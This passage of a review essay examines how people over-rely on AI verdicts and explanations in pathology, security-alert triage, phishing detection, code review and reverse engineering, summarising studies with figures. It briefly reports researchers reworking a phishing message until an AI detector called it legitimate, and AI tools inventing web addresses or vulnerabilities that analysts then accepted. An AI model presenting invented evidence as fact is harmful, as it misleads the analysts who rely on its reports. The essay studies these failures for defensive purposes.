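The AI reduced the average error from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. Below that share, the test can miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment. By this standard, participants abandoned 38 right answers for wrong advice and corrected only 29 wrong ones. The AI may not have caused some of those 38 changes, because an expert whose estimate is near 25% could easily land on the other side when estimating again two weeks later.

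Those 38 cases were about 7% of all 560 estimates made with the AI. The 560 include cases where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so the 7% can't be compared with over-reliance rates based on RSR. The 7% excludes cases where the AI agreed with a participant's own mistake. Such agreement could strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, which the same group studied in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024).

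Time pressure did not make these reversals more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors in them were larger on average with the countdown (27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4), but they varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants did appear to lean on the AI more when rushed. Rosbach and colleagues measured this as:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI's estimate| + |final − first|)

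If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 40%, reliance is 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 50%. Average reliance was 48% without the countdown and 54% with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the formula ignores the direction of the change. If the same pathologist's final estimate were 10%, reliance would be 10 ÷ (50 + 10) = 17%, even though the pathologist moved away from the AI's estimate. Rushed estimates probably vary more from one attempt to the next, which could raise the score even if the AI had no more influence.

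A separate calculation that does take direction into account supports the same conclusion. Under time pressure, the weight of the AI's estimate in the final answer rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the participant's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Relying more on the AI may have been sensible, since the countdown made participants' unaided estimates worse. But participants also shifted their answers towards the AI's estimate when it was inaccurate, though less strongly than when it was accurate.

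More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by about 6 percentage points with each step up a four-level scale, from under five years' experience to over 15. The gap between the least and most experienced was therefore about 18 points, although only two participants had under five years' experience. People who had been more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident in their answers with the AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with it reassured them.

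Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. They also note that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist with a long queue can still spend several minutes on a difficult sample, but that leaves less time for the others.

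## How security analysts use explained alerts

Security analysts also work through long queues, and AI output can reach them at several points before they close an alert. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. Someone at an outside address tries to log in to a company's remote-access network with an employee's username. Two attempts fail, and a third succeeds at 14:06. Within a minute the same address starts sending data to a machine inside the network, and at 14:08 the monitoring software warns of a large transfer.

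The first AI output is often a score, such as 91 out of 100, which determines how soon an analyst looks at the alert. An analyst who opens the alert may then see a list of the features that raised the score, such as failed login attempts and the size of a transfer. These lists mostly repeat what is already in the log. Rastogi and colleagues describe what eight explanation methods would highlight in a failed login by a user called "admin", and nearly all of them pick the username, the address or the failure itself. The analyst cannot tell from these details whether a real employee mistyped a password while travelling.

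*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts investigate alerts at a large university's security operations centre (SOC). They check the outside address against threat databases, search the logs for the internal machine it contacted, identify that device, and look up its owner. They then write a short report and either close the ticket (the record of the alert) or pass it to a senior colleague. A large language model can do these lookups and draft the report, so its explanation can become the official reason for closing the alert.

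The draft depends on what the model looked up. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common ways of using a language model to investigate alerts and found that missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete evidence. A redesigned system that required stronger evidence before closing an alert reduced the share of attacks missed from 40.4% to 3.1%. An analyst who reads only the summary can't easily notice a missing lookup. An attacker may also influence the evidence the system receives.

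### Why a wrongly closed alert costs more

Suppose a company's staff report 1,000 suspicious emails, of which 120 are malicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found a similar rate, 12%, in a sample of emails reported at Microsoft. Suppose also that an AI assistant catches 80% of the malicious emails, and that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right.

| AI's verdict | Malicious emails | Harmless emails | Share of verdicts that are wrong |
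|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 96 | 24 | 20% |
| Not malicious | 24 | 856 | 2.7% |

The assistant raises 24 false alarms and misses 24 attacks, but the missed attacks take much more time to deal with. If an analyst spends ten minutes investigating each false alarm, the 24 false alarms take four hours. A malicious email that the assistant clears stays in someone's inbox. If one in 20 of these emails leads to a break-in that takes 200 hours to clean up, the 24 missed attacks lead to 240 hours of cleanup on average.

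Wrong closures are also harder to find. Analysts investigate every "malicious" verdict, so the team has a chance to notice the one in five that is wrong. About one "not malicious" verdict in 37 is wrong, but usually nobody looks at the email again once an analyst agrees with the verdict. A team that judges the assistant by the cases it investigates will therefore count false alarms but not missed attacks. Even if the team later discovers a break-in, it may not trace it to an email that the assistant cleared.

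### Planted errors in a Microsoft trial

Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested how analysts respond to both kinds of mistake in a randomised trial of the company's phishing assistant. The evidence comes from the vendor, but it includes a result unfavourable to the product.

The 167 participants, all professional security analysts, each judged 25 emails. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another group of 56 saw the assistant's verdicts and could open a file with a short written reason for each. The assistant had made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono created some by reversing its verdicts. For instance, a malicious email imitating Microsoft 365 came with the reason the assistant had given for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono made sure nothing in that reason obviously conflicted with the malicious email.

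When the assistant wrongly labeled a malicious email safe, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those without AI. So about a third of the analysts who would have caught the attack on their own missed it with the assistant (29 ÷ 83). Wrongly labeling safe emails malicious had no clear effect. Analysts accepted 54% of these verdicts, but those without AI also judged 48% of the same emails malicious.

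The assistant therefore misled analysts mainly into the more harmful kind of error. It was partly reasonable for them to defer to it, because Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, compared with 80% of its "malicious" ones.

Microsoft's product normally closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this, arguing that a review adds little because analysts tend to agree with those verdicts. However, analysts overruled 54% of the verdicts that were wrong. Applying the trial's percentages to the 1,000 emails gives a rough estimate of how useful those reviews are.

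| | Attacks missed, out of 120 | False alarms, out of 880 harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts without AI | 21 | 311 |
| Analysts review every email with the AI's verdict | 23 | 133 |
| AI closes "not malicious" emails, analysts review the rest | 36 | 13 |

Analysts who review every email with the assistant's verdicts miss about as many attacks as they would alone, but raise far fewer false alarms. If the assistant closes emails by itself, the team misses 13 more attacks. Catching those 13 would require reviewing 880 emails, about 26 hours of work at the trial's pace, or two hours per attack. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but the totals make sense only in minutes.) Many companies would consider that worthwhile. The estimate is rough because each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email. Bono also found no statistically clear difference between automatic closure and working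 without AI in the share of attacks caught.

Bono estimates that automatic closure lets analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the assistant makes no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from skipping emails the assistant had cleared, and the rest came from its verdicts and reasons.

The trial can't show whether the written reasons made the wrong verdicts more convincing, because no group saw the verdicts without them. Bono also doesn't report how many analysts opened the file. No published experiment appears to have given professional analysts the same wrong verdict on an alert with and without an explanation. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, propose a similar experiment, in which junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure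 while the researchers varied the AI's reasoning, citations and confidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that there are few studies of how such information affects decisions to escalate.

### What analysts did with AI explanations at work

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories added explanation tools to software that analysts were using in live operations, and recorded what the analysts did. In this pilot, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), analysts rarely used the explanations, and their decisions did not become more accurate. Developers therefore can't assume that analysts will read explanations. Analysts used the tools too rarely for the pilot to show whether the explanations would have helped those who read them.

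Analysts are more willing to use a language model when they choose the question. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one organisation asked GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group, 31%, involved understanding, analysing or writing computer commands, and 22% involved writing or editing text. Unlike an explanation of an unfamiliar command, a list of feature scores may not answer a question the analyst already has.

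The university assistant in Banstola and colleagues' study eventually became popular too. During the 14-month study, two of the researchers worked as analysts in the SOC and built the assistant, called the Companion, around the SOC's existing routine. It ran on small models on the SOC's own hardware. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 live tickets between April and July 2026. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their closing reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% of cases.

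In nearly all their disagreements with the Companion, analysts judged the alert less serious than the Companion did. The Companion judged 38 alerts benign, 40 uncertain and 30 malicious. The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, any of which could have hidden an attack. They also closed 26 of the 40 uncertain alerts as benign, and in all seven direct conflicts, the Companion had judged the alert malicious and the analyst judged it benign. Banstola and colleagues see these disagreements as a reassuring sign that analysts did not trust the Companion blindly. The disagreements show that analysts could reject a possible false alarm, but not that they would question a benign verdict.

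The analysts may have been right every time. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed came from one rule about a tunnelling service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels, information the Companion lacked. But nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the study can't distinguish justified agreement from over-reliance, or settle Tilbury and Flowerday's concern that analysts stop looking for evidence that might contradict an automated tool.

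Analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion in the first four weeks, although its written results were accurate. When working without it, they always attached screenshots from threat databases and other tools, and they wanted the same evidence from the Companion. Once the researchers had it capture those screenshots automatically, use increased, and in the last four weeks analysts ran about 48% of the SOC's tickets through it. Near the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

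A screenshot shows what a lookup returned, but not whether the result is relevant. One alert's documentation mentioned a known piece of malware as an example. The Companion looked it up and reported it as though it were on the university's computer, although nothing connected the two. The analyst rejected the Companion's verdict. A genuine screenshot of that lookup would still have seemed to support a false conclusion. Dermatologists had a similar problem with citations that were on the right topic but didn't prove the answer.

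Another draft included a suspicious web address that the Companion had invented, which an analyst discovered only by asking where it came from. Analysts sent follow-up messages on just 17 of the 108 tickets, so they might not have noticed similar inventions in the others. On 26 tickets, they also deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty, so a colleague who later read the report wouldn't know about it.

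### Can analysts check the AI's reasons?

To check an AI's explanation, analysts need to know what a correct one would look like. In Moosmann and colleagues' experiment, 12 analysts working without AI judged 83% of cases correctly, but they gave both a correct verdict and an accurate explanation in only 31% of their decisions (22 of 72). The 39% figure for correct explanations excludes correct verdicts for which the analyst gave no reason.

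The gap between judging an alert correctly and explaining it correctly was widest for an alert about software developers' network traffic, which a special firewall rule allowed. Eleven analysts correctly judged it a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Some confirmed that it had simply felt normal. By contrast, all 12 recognised the company's scheduled vulnerability scan, and eight explained it correctly, because the SOC's inventory clearly identified the scanner.

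These analysts would probably be better at checking an explanation, for example by looking up a firewall rule that an AI mentions, than at writing one. The 31% is therefore not an estimate of how often analysts could tell a right explanation from a wrong one. They also had only half an hour for six cases, and nobody has repeated the test with AI explanations.

However, the study suggests two ways a wrong explanation could get past an analyst. One is that analysts often relied on a sense that the activity was normal. An AI explanation that gives a wrong but ordinary reason for closing an alert would match that sense, so the analyst might have no reason to look further. In four of the study's 24 decisions about real threats, analysts wrongly dismissed the threat as a false alarm, so this sense was not always reliable.

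Some analysts copied the monitoring software's output and gave it as their own explanation. One just repeated the name of the alert, "Suspected Botnet". If analysts copied a language model's explanation instead, their tickets might look well reasoned even if they understood no more than before. That would make it harder for a supervisor to notice that nobody had checked the evidence.

The best-performing analysts compared several fields in the logs with the inventory and looked for related events. Several others complained that information was missing when nearly all of it was in the logs or the inventory. An assistant that shows analysts the relevant records could therefore help even if its reasoning is poor. This may be one reason the Companion's screenshots were more useful to analysts than its written account of the same lookups.

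### Experiments with different displays

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four displays for a security copilot, an AI assistant built into an analyst's software. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, so this is also vendor evidence. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display.

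| Display | Accuracy | Average time | Mental workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The counterfactual display and the combined display both led to clearly higher accuracy than showing confidence alone. The counterfactual display showed what would have changed the AI's recommendation. The written reason was quickest to use, but Rajhans observed that novices sometimes accepted it without question.

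The accuracy figures don't show whether any display reduced over-reliance, because Rajhans doesn't report separate results for wrong recommendations or how often the AI was wrong. Participants changed their initial judgement most often with the combined display, in 23% of cases, but Rajhans doesn't report how many of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing people less information would help. Its system selects the details of an alert that are most likely to be useful and shows how each one counts for or against each type of attack, but it doesn't recommend an answer. Of the 13 participants, 12 had never used an intrusion-detection system. Each participant judged four alerts with all the details, four with only the selected details, and finally four with the option of switching between the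 two.

Accuracy was 65.4% with all the details and 86.5% with the selection, a difference of 11 right answers out of 52. Seven of those 11 came from harmless events that an AI had mistaken for attacks, which everyone got wrong when they saw all the details. The average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Participants seem to have had explanations in every condition, so the improvement came from narrowing down the information rather than from adding explanations.

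With the option to switch, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. Participants said the two views sometimes suggested different answers, and they weren't sure which to believe. Experienced analysts might handle the conflict better. This condition also always came last, when participants may have been tired. The selected details made little difference for attacks that an AI had missed, and 12 of 13 participants recognised the attack with them, compared with 11 without. These cases weren't a good test of misleading advice, because ContextBuddy's own classifier identified all the attacks correctly when it used the selected details.

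Explanations can sometimes expose a doubtful verdict. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) describes a participant in an intrusion-detection study who suspected an attack when the AI judged the activity normal, noting that the AI had highlighted somewhat suspicious values. The paper reports this as a reason for hesitating to rely on the AI. Developers hope explanations will protect users in this way, but this example is only one person's comment.

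The wording of advice may also affect whether analysts accept it. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, gave participants in a simulated SOC alerts with AI recommendations, some deliberately misleading. Participants were more likely to accept recommendations worded assertively than those worded cautiously. Some came to accept the AI's advice almost automatically, while others who had noticed an early mistake kept overriding the AI even after its advice improved.

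These results are hard to assess because Malamas and Koutras don't say how many people took part. They attribute the two patterns partly to whether participants received misleading advice early on, but report that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same AI behaviour. If so, the difference must have come from how people reacted to the early mistakes. The experiment also had no group without explanations.

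### What analysts say they want

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. They conclude that analysts were consistently willing to accept less accurate AI output if its explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. This willingness is a stated attitude, and the interviews support it only weakly. The closest remark came from an analyst who said that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time in about 60% of cases, and that experience would show which cases those were.

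Experience is unlikely to show this for wrongly closed alerts. A less accurate tool is also worth accepting only if its explanations help people catch enough errors. Suppose one tool classifies 95% of alerts correctly without explanations, and another classifies 90% correctly with them. Over 1,000 alerts, the first makes 50 mistakes and the second makes 100. If analysts catch none of the first tool's mistakes, they have to catch half of the second tool's to leave the same number uncorrected.

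During triage, the interviewees wanted a short reason and a next step, such as isolating a computer, and several said they would skip long explanations and feature scores. They trusted reasons that referred to their own organisation or to known threats, such as an email coming from a domain used in an earlier attack. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls when there is too much. They based this on rating what interviewees said, so it doesn't show how detail affects decisions.

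Explanations also take time to read. *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a University at Buffalo School of Management news story written by AI and edited by staff, reports on 32 interviews by doctoral researcher Raghvendra Singh. Practitioners said they had fewer alerts to sort but more evidence, confidence scores and reasoning to assess for each one. Singh calls this "explanation load".

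Singh's interviewees also wanted to be able to defend their decisions to auditors, lawyers or regulators. A written explanation helps with that even if it is wrong, so analysts could value explanations that don't improve their judgement. The interviewees said their confidence in AI rose after visible successes and fell after visible errors. In a SOC, a caught attack is much more visible than a wrongly closed alert, which could make the tool seem more reliable than it is.

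Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers, and asked them to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC. They rated over-reliance highest, mainly because it could let a real attack through. A few interviewees admitted they didn't always check a model's output. One SOC manager expected people to skip a review because earlier answers had been fine, and then to keep skipping reviews until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing.

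They disagreed about whether explanations would prevent this. Many wanted reasoning and sources so they could check an answer, while others warned that citations can be unreliable and that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion. A majority thought that language models should err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would help only if people took the extra warnings seriously. In Banstola and colleagues' study, analysts closed as benign most of the alerts on which the Companion's verdict was uncertain, and more false alarms could make them quicker to do so.

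## AI explanations in phishing, code and malware judgements

People who never see an alert queue also make security decisions. Phone users decide whether a message is really from their bank, developers decide whether code is safe to release, and reverse engineers work out what an unfamiliar program does. An AI system can offer each of them a verdict and a reason, but some verdicts are much easier to check than others. A phone user can quickly check whether a link leads to the bank's own website, but nobody can confirm in a few seconds that a program is harmless.

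### Phishing messages

Phishing messages impersonate a trusted organisation to get passwords, money or personal details. In Bono's trial, even professional analysts missed many more malicious emails when an assistant had wrongly cleared them. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Walk Me Through It?*, tested members of the public on text messages. Their system, SmishX, uses GPT-4o. It follows the link in a message to its final destination, looks up the domain's history, examines the page, and compares the address with that of the company the message claims to come from. It then writes a detailed report and condenses it into a few sentences. It classified 98.8% of 1,200 real messages correctly.

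In the first of two studies, 125 Americans, 40% of them aged 65 or over, judged ten messages before and after reading the short explanation. Half of the messages were phishing, and the AI was right about all ten. Participants' accuracy rose from 71.2% to 92.8%. It rose most on genuine messages, from 59.4% to 88.5%, because participants had been too suspicious of them at first. On phishing messages it rose from 83.0% to 97.1%.

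In the second study, another 50 people judged the same ten messages plus a phishing message that the researchers had reworked until SmishX called it legitimate. At first, 24 people recognised it as phishing. After reading the explanation, only six of them kept the right answer, an RSR of 25%.

People gave up their suspicions about as readily when the AI was right to call a message legitimate as when it was wrong. In the first study, the share of genuine messages that participants judged to be phishing fell from 40.6% to 11.5%. Assuming nobody abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed, they dropped about 72% of their mistaken suspicions. In the second study, participants dropped 75% (18 of 24) of their correct suspicions. So there is no sign that the explanations helped people tell a right "legitimate" verdict from a wrong one. But the 75% figure comes from a single message, and neither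 study had a group that saw the verdict without an explanation, so the explanations may not have caused the switching.

Of the six people who rejected the AI's mistaken verdict, two pointed to odd wording, two distrusted the shortened link and one didn't know the service. Shortened links, which hide the real destination, were also a common reason for rejecting the AI's correct verdicts on genuine messages.

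Participants couldn't follow the links, because the researchers had masked part of each address for safety. They could open the detailed report to see the evidence, but 97 of the 125 people in the first study never did. Even so, 85 of the 125 wanted the report to remain available.

*Sage Advice?* (Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with prediction-only advice in an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether 80 emails were spam, using details such as whether an email contained a link or spelling errors. They all saw a model's prediction for every email and, for most emails, a graph or table of the three or seven features that had mattered most to the model. The model was right 50% of the time for one group and 88% for the other.

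None of the explanations improved accuracy. When the model wrongly cleared a spam email, people were more likely to agree with it if they saw more features, especially in the group with the more accurate model. That group was better at spotting the model's false alarms, so its members weren't accepting every verdict. Stites and colleagues created the errors by reversing the verdict without changing the features, so the features that had marked an email as spam accompanied a "not spam" verdict. If anything, this should have made the mistakes easier to catch. But the presentation of the results gives no percentages, and each person with the more accurate model saw only one wrongly cleared email per display.

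The tone of an explanation may matter as well as its content. In the phishing half of *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, 34 people judged three emails alone and three with a chatbot based on Llama 2. The chatbot pointed to specific parts of the email in 98% of its answers, but stated a firm conclusion in only about half. The odds that a person followed the advice were about 4.8 times as high when the chatbot stated a firm conclusion. Participants corrected 14 mistakes after correct advice, ignored correct advice in eight cases and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in three. The researchers didn't assign the tone at random, so the chatbot may have sounded surer about emails that were easier to judge.

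A chatbot can also change which details people consider. In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) asked 295 people to judge four emails, and about half of the participants had help from a GPT-3.5 chatbot. Accuracy was 70.8% with the chatbot and 72.5% without it. When people explained their verdict on a fake Netflix email, 45% of those with the chatbot mentioned the sender's address, compared with 90% of those without it. For the link, the figures were 32% and 76%. More people mentioned the wording when they had the chatbot.

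This did no harm on the Netflix email, which about 96% of both groups recognised. It could matter for a well-written fake, where the address may be the only thing wrong. The experiment provides little evidence about wrong verdicts, because the chatbot answered live and the researchers hadn't set its answers in advance.

Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, gave 489 people generic tips, accurate advice about the specific email, or similar advice that was sometimes wrong. Email-specific advice worked better than generic tips, but errors in it could reduce accuracy.

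Explanations can't help when the system issues no warning, as with an unmarked mammogram. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) describes a tool that generated warnings with explanations for 94% of 7,091 live phishing websites. Visitors to the other 400 or so would have had no explanation.

### Code written or reviewed with AI

AI code assistants usually provide code with no assurance that it is secure, but a developer who accepts it unchecked is relying on it to be. In the best-known early study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Today's assistants are far more capable, so the study is better evidence about people's confidence than about the security of current AI-written code.

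*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 44 professional developers completed tasks involving security functions, with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them produce working code, particularly on harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution either way. This shows that whether code works is a poor guide to whether it is secure. The result doesn't show that Copilot was harmless, because the number of fully secure solutions was already zero without it and could not fall.

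In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), twelve participants said they trusted suggestions from Google's Gemini because its explanations were informative. One said they trusted the code because ["Gemini explained the code properly"](#) and added comments to it. Comments describe what code is meant to do, which may not be what it does. On average, participants rated the security of their own code 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with the free version of Gemini and 5.48 with the paid version. These differences are small, and higher confidence is only a problem if the code is less secure than participants think.

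*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found that developers placed similar trust in routine template code and in security-critical code. They had also begun to think about security when reviewing code instead of when writing it, so they are less likely to prevent mistakes that the review would miss.

Many companies use static analysis tools to look for security flaws in their source code without running it. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) describes an AI system that explains these tools' findings and shows a trail of evidence through the code. In an experiment, 24 people used both this system and an earlier version that gave only text. They found the new system easier to use and proposed better fixes with it, but they rated the evidence trail as no more trustworthy than the earlier version's text. In interviews, they said they trusted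 their own reading of the code and valued the trail because it took them to the right place quickly.

This seems a healthy way to use an explanation, but the system can only explain the verdict the scanning tool has already reached. If the tool reports a flaw that isn't there, the system still has to generate a justification for it, much as GPT-4V had to justify wrong diagnoses in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments. Usability ratings and better fixes don't show whether a developer would reject a false finding.

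AI reviewers seem to reject correct code often. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises a test by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of the same hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct versions, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. If 5 of every 100 code changes contained a bug, a model that caught all five but rejected 30% of the correct changes would reject about 33 changes, about 28 of them wrongly. Following such a model would mostly waste time, but developers used to false alarms might also dismiss a real one. The test covered ordinary bugs in hardware designs, so the balance between false alarms and missed bugs could be different for security flaws.

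The riskier mistake is a false claim that code is safe. To measure over-reliance on such claims, a study would need to show reviewers the same wrong verdict with and without an explanation. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) used a suitable task: 34 people saw AI review comments and explanations and accepted or rejected code changes. Only some of them were professional developers, and in a five-person pilot some participants finished so fast that the researchers suspected shallow reviewing. The studies of Copilot and Gemini asked people to write code, so they can't measure how much reviewers over-rely on false safety claims.

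### Unfamiliar programs

Reverse engineers study programs whose source code they don't have, for example to find out whether a file is malware. They use a decompiler to turn machine instructions back into something like source code, but the result usually lacks the names and comments that would explain it. A language model can suggest names, summarise each function (a self-contained piece of the program) and point out possible vulnerabilities.

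Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, observed 24 novices with an average of two years' experience and 24 experts with an average of six. Each participant studied two small programs of 26 functions and wrote an explanation of how to retrieve hidden text. They could use a language model for one program, chosen at random. Two researchers scored each explanation out of eight. The rate of understanding was the score divided by the minutes spent.

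With the model, novices' rate roughly doubled and was no longer clearly different from the experts' rate, which didn't change significantly. Experts worked through several standard algorithms much faster with the model but spent far longer on two custom functions.

Some of the novices' improvement may have come from copying. Participants earned a point for each standard algorithm they mentioned, three in one program and two in the other. The model named functions of this kind correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people, so a novice could earn points by repeating the model's label without understanding the code. Participants who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better, but there was no such relationship for names the model inserted.

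Of the 96 written explanations, 20 contained a misunderstanding, ten from people using the model and ten from people without it, so the model didn't make misunderstandings more common overall. But three people each described a nonexistent vulnerability that the model had suggested. All three had spent more than three times as long as average on the function concerned. Unlike the people who never opened the detailed report on a text message, they had plenty of time to examine the claim but still accepted it.

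Other participants caught the model's false claims. One expert noted that it had reported a memory flaw that wasn't there. Participants asked the model to look for vulnerabilities 34 times, but Basque and colleagues don't report how many of the answers were false, so the three cases can't be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance. People who used this feature more also understood the programs less well (correlation of −0.35), perhaps because it misled them or because people who were already struggling asked for more help.

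Experts were still tempted to defer to the LLM. One admitted to going faster and ["relying a bit too much on the LLM support"](#), and sometimes missing important details as a result. Many experts also praised features that had made no measurable difference to their performance.

The programs were purpose-built puzzles without the disguises common in malware, and participants used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models probably invent fewer flaws. More importantly for malware, the models never told a participant that a dangerous program was harmless, so the experiment can't show how often an analyst would accept that mistake.

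### What it takes to check each verdict

The real domain of a link is the easiest of these things to check. Someone who knows the bank's address can compare it with the link in seconds, and a mismatch is strong evidence of phishing. If the link is shortened, they first need a tool to see where it leads. Yet people often skip even an easy check. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) attribute successful phishing partly to inattention, more than to a lack of education.

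Code can be almost as easy to check when the AI says that it is broken and supplies a failing test, because the developer can run the test. But many real reviews have no comprehensive tests, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) points out, so the reviewer has to judge from the written requirement and the code. A passing test is also much weaker evidence than a failing one, because it shows only that the code handled one situation correctly. The developers using Copilot produced plenty of code that worked but was not secure.

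Checking a program's behaviour usually takes longest. An analyst can run it on an isolated computer and record what it does, which may confirm a claim that it is malicious. If nothing harmful happens, the program may still behave differently on another day or machine. Participants in the reverse-engineering experiment couldn't run the programs, so they had one fewer way to test the vulnerabilities the model had invented.

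For code and programs, an explanation is most useful when the AI claims to have found something wrong, because it can point to a line or action that the user can examine. A claim that everything is safe covers the whole program, like an "all clear" on a mammogram, and no short explanation can make that quick to check. We should therefore expect people to have more trouble catching false assurances about code and programs than about links. The phishing experiments give some idea of how people respond to false assurances, but there is very little such evidence for code or malware.

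## Design choices that change over-reliance

If developers can't make an AI's verdict quick to check, they can still change when people see it, what appears beside it, and how often the system raises an alarm. These changes usually take time or reduce the benefit of correct advice.

### Deciding before seeing the AI

The simplest change is to hide the AI's answer until users have given their own. A doctor who has already written "heart failure" has a reason to look again when the AI answers "pneumonia". In Xu and colleagues' skin experiments, people seemed to defer to the AI somewhat less when they answered first.

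The case against comes from research on how doctors diagnose. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* that doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds, and that these determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A doctor who has settled on one diagnosis may not have asked a question that would have pointed to another.

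Kostopoulou and colleagues tested whether it matters when doctors see a list of possible diagnoses. In their study, 297 GPs in England each diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking for symptoms, examination findings and test results. Some worked alone, while others saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before they could ask anything. The rest gave a diagnosis first and then saw which other diagnoses their questions hadn't ruled out. GPs were right 63% of the time alone, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one, and only the early list was clearly better than no list.

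However, every list included the correct diagnosis, so the experiment did not test the effect of wrong early advice. The lists were also long and in random order, which gave GPs little to anchor on, whereas an AI system that opens with "pneumonia" gives them much more. In a study by Cusacovich and colleagues, family doctors included the right diagnosis more often when they saw live suggestions during a consultation, but they may also have adopted more of the wrong suggestions. Their consultations took 10.7% longer.

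*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared having the AI analyze a case first with having the clinician do so. The system, built on GPT-4, combined the two analyses and pointed out disagreements. The 70 American clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician went first, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources alone, they scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 points. The AI scored about 90% by itself, so the trial mostly tested how clinicians use good advice.

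Letting clinicians go first also seems to have made the AI less independent, because it received their answers before giving its own. In a sample of these cases, its analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An AI that repeats a clinician's diagnoses is a poor check on them. Developers could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's.

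In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) used an AI that gradually failed. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first, and half answered before seeing it and could then revise. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none.

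The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings. People who answered before seeing its advice were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Because there were only two possible answers, every mistake matched the AI's advice, so the two groups followed wrong advice 48% and 35% of the time, respectively. With 24 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that answering first helped.

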